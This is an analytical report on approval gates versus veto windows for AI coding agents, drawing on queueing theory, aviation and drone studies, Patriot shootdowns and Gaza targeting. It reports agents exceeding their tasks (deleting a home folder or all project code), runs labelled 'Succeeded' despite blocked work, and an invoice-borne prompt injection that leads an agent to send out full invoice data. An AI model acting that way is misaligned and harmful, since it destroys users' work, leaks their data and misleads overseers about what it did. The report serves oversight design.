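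Claude Code has an approval gate with a countdown that ends in a refusal. In two of its more autonomous modes, a terminal command that would delete something like the user's whole home folder brings up a prompt with a two-minute limit. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody answers, the software denies the command and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, the software immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

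When an agent carries on after a refusal, the refusal can be hard to notice. Claude Code can run scheduled tasks in the cloud, and Anthropic warns that a run marked "Succeeded" may not have finished its job. The label means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so the user has to read the transcript to find any work the agent couldn't complete. Ending the run makes the problem more obvious but leaves the rest of the night's work undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described ending a run that had no screen after the automated reviewer had blocked several actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such runs continue without the blocked action.

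The default for cloud tasks has moved the other way, toward waiting for a person. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, these tasks ran without approval prompts. Now an automated reviewer decides most approval requests, but some stop the run until a person answers.

Other settings let the agent go ahead. Claude Code's "bypass permissions" mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the user's computer. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own machines, can use Codex to do the work. By default, its local Codex sessions have full access and don't ask for approval. OpenClaw's *Codex harness* explains that this is so unattended work doesn't stop for prompts "that nobody is around to answer".

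OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a separate system for approving commands. Its "askFallback" setting decides what happens when a command needs approval but the software can't reach any screen to ask on. The default is "deny". A user can change it to permit only commands on an approved list, or to "full", which permits everything. Under "full", the lack of an answer counts as approval, but there is no veto window because the software can't show anyone the question.

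If an agent has to wait until morning for an answer, the files may change in the meantime. OpenClaw therefore ties an approval to the exact command and, where it can, to the script file that the command will run. If that file changes between the approval and the run, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. Similarly, Anthropic lets a prompt that the user wrote earlier start a cloud task and tell the agent what to do, but doesn't count it as the user's consent to a particular action during the run.

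## How much time does asking permission cost?

To answer an approval request, the developer has to notice it, finish any earlier requests, and then read it, decide and reply. Reading faster shortens the queue and the review, but the delay before the developer notices the request is often the longest.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) measured these delays for people who each supervised four simulated combat drones. A drone that needed attention might wait because its supervisor hadn't noticed, was busy with another drone, or was still working out what to do. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, while being busy with another drone accounted for only 5% and 11%. These drones needed help with much more than approvals, but their supervisors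 were at their screens throughout, and a developer in a meeting could easily take longer to notice a request.

The software often puts no limit on this delay. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tests of five harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and its user. Four let an approval request wait indefinitely.

### One reviewer and several agents

Suppose one developer reviews requests from several coding agents. Each review takes 45 seconds on average, so the developer can handle 80 an hour. If each agent sends 10 requests an hour, four agents keep the developer busy only half the time, but some requests still wait. If three arrive within a few seconds, the third has to wait while the developer reviews the other two.

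Queueing theory's simplest formula for the average wait, known as M/M/1, assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If ρ is the share of time the developer is busy, the average wait before a review starts is ρ / (1 − ρ) × 45 seconds.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Developer busy | Average wait before review | Average time until reply |
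|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.5% | 6 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 4 | 40 | 50% | 45 seconds | 1 min 30 s |
| 6 | 60 | 75% | 2 min 15 s | 3 min |
| 7 | 70 | 87.5% | 5 min 15 s | 6 min |
| 8 | 80 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from six agents to seven increases requests by only a sixth but more than doubles the wait. With eight agents, the developer could keep up only by never being idle. Because requests arrive at random, the developer will sometimes be idle, and has no spare capacity to make up the lost time.

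Absences also cause longer delays when the developer is nearly fully occupied. If the developer takes an hour for lunch, four agents will send about 40 requests during that hour. The developer can review 80 an hour while 40 new ones arrive, so the backlog takes about an hour to clear. Seven agents will send about 70 requests during the same lunch, and the backlog will shrink by only 10 an hour, so clearing it takes about seven hours.

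*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a more general formula to human review of AI work, in which the wait also depends on how much review times vary. Suppose nine requests in ten take 5 seconds to review and the tenth takes 6 minutes 45 seconds. The average review time is still 45 seconds, but with four agents the average wait rises from 45 seconds to about three minutes. Real approval requests may well vary more like this, since a developer can recognise many commands at a glance.

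In their model, a busy reviewer also has a reason to check less, because time spent on one item delays all the others. As the queue grows, the reviewer lets more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked. This may not save time, because the same people may have to fix the resulting mistakes. A short queue can also be a sign of careless reviewing. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

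Cutting out requests that don't need a person is a safer way to shorten the queue. If standing permissions halved the seven agents' requests, the average wait would fall from 5 minutes 15 seconds to 35 seconds. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) offers a simpler model for financial firms, which adds a fixed human response time to each case that goes to review. If one case in ten goes to a reviewer who takes four hours, the average delay is 24 minutes, although nine cases in ten have no delay. Because the response time is fixed, this model doesn't include the extra time saved when a shorter queue lets reviewers reach each request sooner.

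### Agents that stop while they wait

The M/M/1 figures apply when agents keep sending requests while earlier ones are still open, for instance because they can work on another part of the job. But many agents stop and wait for an answer, as the coding agent did before deleting the 214 files, and they can't add to the queue while they wait. If each of these agents works for six minutes on average before it asks, the average wait is about 18 seconds with four agents, 50 seconds with seven and 66 seconds with eight.

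The waits are shorter only because the agents are doing less. Even a single agent with an attentive developer stops for 45 seconds after every six minutes of work, so it spends 11% of its time waiting. With eight agents, each spends 24% of its time waiting, and with sixteen, about half.

Robotics researchers use a rule of thumb called *fan-out* to estimate how many machines one person can run. They divide the time a machine can work unattended by the time each interaction takes, and add one. For these agents, 360 seconds divided by 45, plus one, gives nine. The rule assumes that the machines never need attention at the same moment and that the person always notices at once. Mitchell and colleagues therefore add the waiting time to the interaction time. If each request waits 75 seconds for the developer, the limit falls from nine agents to four.

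Research on drones and missiles also suggests that the limit depends heavily on how often each machine needs help. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review experiments in which one person supervised several machines. People could manage up to twelve simulated Tomahawk missiles, which flew themselves and needed only high-level instructions. The estimate for combat drones on a mission against air defences was five.

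### The delay under a veto

A veto saves time only when the notice period is shorter than the time the human would take to reply to a request, because the agent normally has to wait for the period to end. If a developer would have approved the deletion within 90 seconds, half an hour's notice delays it, unless the notice also has a "go ahead now" button.

A short notice period may leave too little time to read the notice. Suppose the seven agents send notices instead of requests and act after five minutes, and the developer still reads every notice in order, spending an average of 45 seconds on each. Under the queueing model, about 43% of the actions would happen before the developer finished reading their notices. With four agents, the figure is about 4%. The developer's workload is the same, but a backlog now leads to unreviewed actions instead of idle agents.

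### Experiments with both regimes

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise one, two or four simulated drones. The participants worked manually, approved the computer's proposals, or had a limited time to veto them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people performed best and were most aware of the situation when they approved proposals, although they didn't always rate their workload as lower. Manual performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose. So with up to four drones, the time spent approving didn't cancel out the benefit of the computer's help.

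Ruff and other colleagues compared approval and veto again in 2004, with two or four drones, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. Participants tended to carry out the computer's proposal themselves before the countdown ended, which made the veto condition much like the approval one. The researchers then used four drones throughout and varied the time allowed for a veto. Approval and veto still performed about equally, but shorter time limits raised workload and worsened performance. In their review, Cummings and colleagues count both the 2002 and 2004 studies as evidence for approval, although the 2004 study, as described here, does not seem to favor it.

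A later study also found neither regime clearly better. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, compared the two in a drone simulator, using pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither. They found no significant difference in performance, workload or awareness between the regimes or between the groups. This is evidence against a large advantage for either regime in that kind of task, though it doesn't prove that they are equally good.

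The most favorable result for a veto comes from Mitchell and colleagues' own experiment. Twelve people each supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions, with three people using each of four versions of the software. In one version, the computer gave the person up to 30 seconds' notice, then armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected. In the other three, the person had to arm and fire. Drones spent the least time waiting in the veto version. The veto group also destroyed more targets by mistake than two of the other three groups, but the whole experiment produced only eight such mistakes, too few to support a conclusion.

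This is weak evidence against requiring approval, because none of the versions had the computer prepare a shot and ask for approval. The researchers left that arrangement out because they considered it similar to ones they were already testing. Some of the time saved under the veto may have come from automating the arming and firing, and a system that asks for approval could automate those steps too.

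*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) comes closer to isolating the effect of giving final approval. Twelve pilots flew a simulated aircraft and monitored its lights and gauges while a computer found and identified targets on the ground. In one condition the pilot had to release the weapon, and in the other the computer released it without offering a veto. Pilots kept to the flight path more accurately when the computer released the weapon, but they responded faster to the lights and gauges when they released it themselves (3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81). They reported no difference in workload. With only about one target a minute, giving final approval was a small burden and may even have helped the pilots stay alert.

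Checking an automated system's work can also take more time than the automation saves. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment in which people planned routes for one or three drones. They took longer when the software was highly automated, because it sometimes made mistakes and they spent time verifying its work.

These experiments give little reason to expect a veto to be much faster than an approval gate when an attentive person supervises a few machines. They provide almost no evidence about what happens when that person has gone home, which is when an approval gate causes the longest delays.

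Whether people want to be asked also depends on how much time they have. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most said they strongly preferred automation that needed their consent, most often citing control as the reason. They leaned more towards automation that could act on its own when time was short, when their workload was high, or when the task was less critical. For a task that is both urgent and critical, such as avoiding a collision, the urgency favours letting the automation act on its own, but the criticality favours requiring consent.

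### What coding agents gain from fewer interruptions

Most of the figures from deployed agents come from Anthropic, which made *auto mode* the default in Claude Code in August 2026. In auto mode, a separate model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look harmful. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

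Asking less often saves more time when people are slow to answer. Suppose an agent used to ask after every six minutes of work and now asks after every 54. If the developer took 45 seconds to reply, the agent gains about 11% more working time. If a reply took ten minutes, the agent's working time more than doubles, from 38% of the day to 84%.

Letting an agent act without asking saves the most time at night. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m. In the morning he had three *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. If the agent had needed his approval at 10:05 p.m., it might have done nothing until he woke up.

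Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests. But before August, people had to switch it on themselves. Developers who run several agents at once, or who have a lot of routine work, had the most reason to do so, and they would probably have submitted more code anyway. Some of the 25% may therefore reflect who chose auto mode. Anthropic could measure the effect better by giving the setting to a random half of its users.

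More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished work either. Someone still had to read the three that were waiting at Nuro in the morning. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI can speed up the first draft but move the bottleneck to the people who review and repair it.

Neither figure measures the benefit of a veto. The automated reviewer approves or blocks an action before it happens, so auto mode mostly replaces slow human approval with fast automated approval.

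### When speed has value

According to Cummings and colleagues, Patriot missile crews had about 15 seconds to veto a shot in the Iraq war. A person who needed 45 seconds to approve each shot would always have been too late, but 15 seconds is also very little time to decide whether to object.

In most office work, though, a report or code change that arrives six minutes late is usually just as useful. Delay matters more in an emergency, such as the stolen password, or when hundreds of small waits add up over a long job.

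In the deletion example, waiting ten hours until morning cost $20, or $2 an hour. At that rate, the average six-minute wait with seven agents costs 20 cents. The 45-second review costs another dollar if the developer's time is worth $80 an hour. Asking therefore costs $1.20, while a harmful deletion could cost $10,000. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a harmful deletion is above about 1 in 8,300, provided that the developer would catch the mistake. For tests whose worst outcome is a $5 computing bill, asking is worthwhile only if nearly one run in four would go wrong.

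Some users already make a rough version of this calculation. An engineer at Gusto, a business technology company, told Vorwerck that he normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. He weighs the time he would save against how likely a mistake is and "how catastrophic that would be".

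## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

Spending $1.20 on a developer's review of a deletion that could cost $10,000 is worthwhile if the developer notices problems. But in an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, about six in seven people approved a dangerous command.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

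Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
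| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the software could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the software alone. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the software let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. Some of this drop may be because people who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even before they'd had much time to get tired, so fatigue can't be the main explanation.

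### How much weight the result can bear

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. A developer whose own files are at risk might well read commands more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was judging their work, which gave them a reason to be careful that most developers don't have.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result a week before it began making auto mode the default. It reports no figures from the experiment for harmless commands, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100% on the harmful ones. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, found it easy to believe that software does better than people who have to approve actions constantly. But he noted that 11% of the harmful commands still got past the software, and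 he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its protection against attackers.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were doing real work and had something to lose, but they also chose their own settings. Some people, like the engineer at Gusto, switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous, which could by itself make the rate of harm higher in manual sessions.

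The exact 13.6% rate therefore probably doesn't apply to developers in general. Even if it did, asking could still be worthwhile. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful deletions, the $1.20 review pays for itself when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 1,100, instead of 1 in 8,300. Few people could rule out that much risk for 214 files they hadn't looked at. When mistakes would cost less, a reviewer who misses so many is hard to justify.

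### Rare harm and approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of care in people who are asked to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfectly careful developer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

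Reading requests carefully rarely changes the decision. Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Spending 45 seconds on each takes 75 minutes a day, and the developer finds something to refuse about once every ten working days. A developer who approves everything unread saves that time and gets the same result on the other nine days, so they see no harm from the habit until a harmful request arrives.

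Frequent interruptions make people even less likely to catch harmful actions. Wang and colleagues say users become "OK-button machines". They give the example of asking Claude Code to reorganise the part of a program that handles logins, which can produce dozens of prompts that each pull the developer away from other work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point by comparing a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred.

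Many people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The human's role in approving actions contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". These 80 cases are little evidence of whether people can spot a bad request, because the users weren't shown one, but they do illustrate what can happen when people are asked so often that they turn the prompts off.

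The 290 reports can't show how often approval fails, because people file reports about bad experiences, not about deletions they refused in time. The reports are more useful for showing how approval fails.

### Commands that don't show their effects

In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. A prompt usually shows the command the agent proposes to run, but the user needs to know what it will do to their files, which can be hard to tell from the command.

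Zhong and colleagues show an approval prompt from Codex after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result. It looked alarming but was harmless. A harmful command can also look routine. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like it just installs a program, but approving it runs whatever code is in setup.py, and the prompt looks the same whether or not that code is malicious.

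Even a short command can mislead a reviewer. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home folder, because the command line treats that character as shorthand for it. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to know this and notice that the agent hadn't marked the character as an ordinary name.

Reading a prompt more carefully helps only if it shows the information needed to judge the action. For the 214 old files, a prompt might show a "find" command that deletes everything ending in .old. The developer could study that command for ten minutes and not learn that last night's build used three of the files. To find out, they would have to investigate outside the prompt, which takes far longer than 45 seconds.

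When a user approves a harmful action, the harm is often permanent. In 40% of the reports with information about recovery, the user couldn't reverse at least some of the loss. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but only after the agent had acted.

### When the automation does more than expected

Aviation researchers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. Billings had warned that a pilot's consent must be informed, and *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether it was. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. During each descent, the aircraft's automation proposed how to carry out instructions from air traffic control, and the pilots could reject its proposals. Every descent contained a different conflict for them to find.

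In some descents, the instruction itself was wrong. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999) gives the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In others, the instruction made sense, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or did the job in an undesirable way.

Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation continue, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at noticing problems with how the automation carried out an instruction, and were most likely to miss these problems when it did more than they expected.

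Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the instruments that will confirm what they expect, and an extra action shows up where they have no reason to look. For example, when a pilot selected a new runway, some flight computers also deleted the altitude limits for the descent. Pilots saw the new runway they expected, so they often didn't check whether the limits were still there.

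In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or little trust in the automation. The second finding suggests that telling people to be suspicious of a machine isn't enough to make them good at checking it.

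These trained professionals had a conflict to find on every descent, so neither rarity nor hundreds of prompts can explain why they missed so many. The experiment is 25 years old and concerns a much simpler kind of automation, but coding agents make the same kind of mistake. In 50 of the 290 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. One user asked an agent to delete only the files the agent had created, and it deleted all the project's code. A developer reviewing that command would correctly find that it deletes the agent's files, but would also have to check what else it deletes.

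### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Sometimes every request is harmless when considered alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file called report.csv. Later the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks normal. Nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule to send only the totals.

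One experiment tested whether a better approval prompt would help people catch harmful actions. Eighty volunteers each answered 12 requests, half of them harmful, and saw one of four kinds of prompt. About a third of the harmful requests were recognisable as harmful from the request alone, and the rest only from what the agent had done earlier.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
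|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log version, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. In the invoice example, the summary would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. People would still have to judge for themselves whether this broke the rule.

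It is uncertain whether the summary helps people more than the log does. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. When a request's harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 requests whether they saw the summary or the log.

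Half the requests in this study were harmful, far more than normal, so the volunteers expected harm and could refuse many requests with little downside. With the summary, they refused about 14% of the harmless requests. At that rate, if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a developer would refuse about 140 harmless requests for each harmful one received. Hardly anyone would tolerate that for long, so developers would probably become more lenient and miss more harmful requests.

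Better prompts also take longer to read. The summary roughly doubled the median decision time compared with the short description. If review time doubled from 45 to 90 seconds for the developer in the queueing example, four agents would fully occupy them instead of eight. Reviewers have time for informative prompts only if they receive fewer prompts.

### Approving targets in Gaza

Armed forces face the same problem when software proposes targets faster than people can check them. The best-known case is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed up to 1,200 people in Israel. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military disputes important parts of it.

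*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

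Testimony in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) describes an officer who did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added value as a human". The officer would assume a mistake if the system had marked a woman, but the check could catch no other kind of error, so a wrongly marked man would pass. According to Abraham, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been on it by mistake. Ynetnews reports that the army had approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put the system's accuracy at 90%.

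The pressure for speed came from senior officers. Abraham quotes a 2021 book by the commander of Israel's main signals intelligence unit, who described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Software can remove the first bottleneck, but then many more targets await approval. As +972 Magazine later wrote, generating targets quickly creates a need to authorise them quickly.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation of the rules for approving strikes, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. It reports that an order issued on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that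 no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five civilians, and rarely ten or more. Under the new order, mid-ranking officers needed a senior commander's authorisation only if a target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or hospital.

A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The military removed that limit two days later. So an officer could now approve strikes that risked much more harm, with less review from above, while the number of targets rose. The air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five officers told the Times that the military encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

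Some units checked targets more carefully than others. Some officers told the Times that they confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement published by the Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm individually. It told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. It also acknowledged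 changing its rules of engagement after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently followed the law in an unprecedented kind of conflict.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military describes what its directives required and the officers describe what some units did. The Times's finding that verification varied between units makes the 20-second checks more plausible, but it doesn't show how common they were. Nobody has published how many proposed targets officers rejected, so there is no figure to compare with the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment.

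*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence research institute, says the hurried checks probably resulted from a mix of fatigue, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The pilots and volunteers in the experiments faced little such pressure to approve. An officer who spent an hour on each target would have been going against what superiors wanted, so a clearer screen alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

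The officers' accounts from Gaza also bear on the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake. If they are accurate, a reviewer with dozens of decisions to make in a day can spend only 20 seconds on one, even when it is about someone's life. But the reviewers' own lives were not at risk, and a developer who could lose their own work may be more careful.

### Requests that people can judge

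Approval works better when a person gets few requests and can see what each one would do. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger, but the higher rejection rate suggests that they read the plans.

Zhong and colleagues propose that people review the effects of an agent's commands instead of approving each command. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. The system still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a file of passwords, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded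 as often as before and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the harmful changes during the final review, but might miss them.

The request to delete 214 files could improve in the same way. The developer would see, instead of a "find" command, that nobody had opened 211 of the files for a year and that last night's build had used the other three. That would be enough for most developers to decide whether to approve the deletion. For changes to live systems where a mistake would do serious damage, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

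*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, hypothesizes that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely. If so, they may be relying on their ability to stop the agent later.

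## Do people step in when they must stop an action themselves?

A developer who counts on stopping the agent later has to do several things in time. Suppose the agent posts a notice that it will erase the 214 old files at three o'clock, and last night's build used three of them. The veto works only if all of these happen:

1. The developer notices the message.
2. The developer understands that the build needs some of the files.
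3. The developer decides to object.
4. The developer sends the stop, for instance by pressing the cancel button.
5. The stop takes effect before the agent erases anything.

If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, all five succeed 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, and the agent erases the files the other 41% of the time. Under an approval gate, the same developer loses the files only if they see the request and wrongly approve it. With the same figures for the first three steps, the chance of that is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 17%.

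The gate loses this advantage if it makes people judge much less carefully. In this example, the gate would let through more harm than the veto if developers refused fewer than about 55% of the harmful requests they saw. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that experiment didn't test a veto, and people may tire of reading veto notices too.

### How Patriot came to fire by default

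The US Army's Patriot air defence system allows both kinds of oversight. In *semi-automatic* mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in *automatic* mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight for a short time after launch.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the Army moved from the first mode to the second. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He says the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies found that the automatic mode handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

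That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Operators had too little time to work through each engagement by hand, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and began to rely on the automatic mode. The Army also cut the training and experience of the crews who were supposed to supervise that mode.

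In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this course, and he says that his conversations with Patriot's developers achieved nothing. His account calls for some caution because his warning came true, but his 2007 report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, draws on the Army's own inquiries and tests. The tests had shown that the software sometimes misidentified what it was tracking. The Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it, and Patriot's culture stressed "trusting the system without question".

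The automatic mode did its job. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. US Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the war, or roughly one for every 20,000 of the coalition's approximately 41,000 sorties. Yet these mistakes made up 18% of the 11 US engagements. When real targets are this rare, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. Crews couldn't easily have learned this from experience, because the 11 engagements were spread across up to 40 US units.

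### Was the Tornado a failed veto?

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. Its *IFF*, the equipment that answers a radio challenge to identify an aircraft as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery challenged the aircraft, got no reply, and fired a missile that killed both airmen.

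The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) states that the Patriot crew launched the missile after having about one minute to decide. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command also concluded that the crew fired, in line with the rules of engagement. It found no negligence and disciplined no one. These findings don't quite support the many accounts in which the software fired and people failed to stop it.

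Neither account gives the firing mode. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe Patriot's modes as management by consent and by exception, but say only that the shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. The official wording fits a crew that approved a bad shot better than one that failed to veto it, so the Tornado shootdown is weak evidence about whether people veto bad actions.

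The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but the word refers to its communications. Its communications equipment was on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF check that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought that a better view of the wider situation would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

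It also found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly and engage early, so it was of little use to them that they had one minute, rather than the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for vetoing a Patriot shot.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They kept the system in automatic mode but improvised an approval gate by having units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

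In April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing*, an article on the role of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director, the officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

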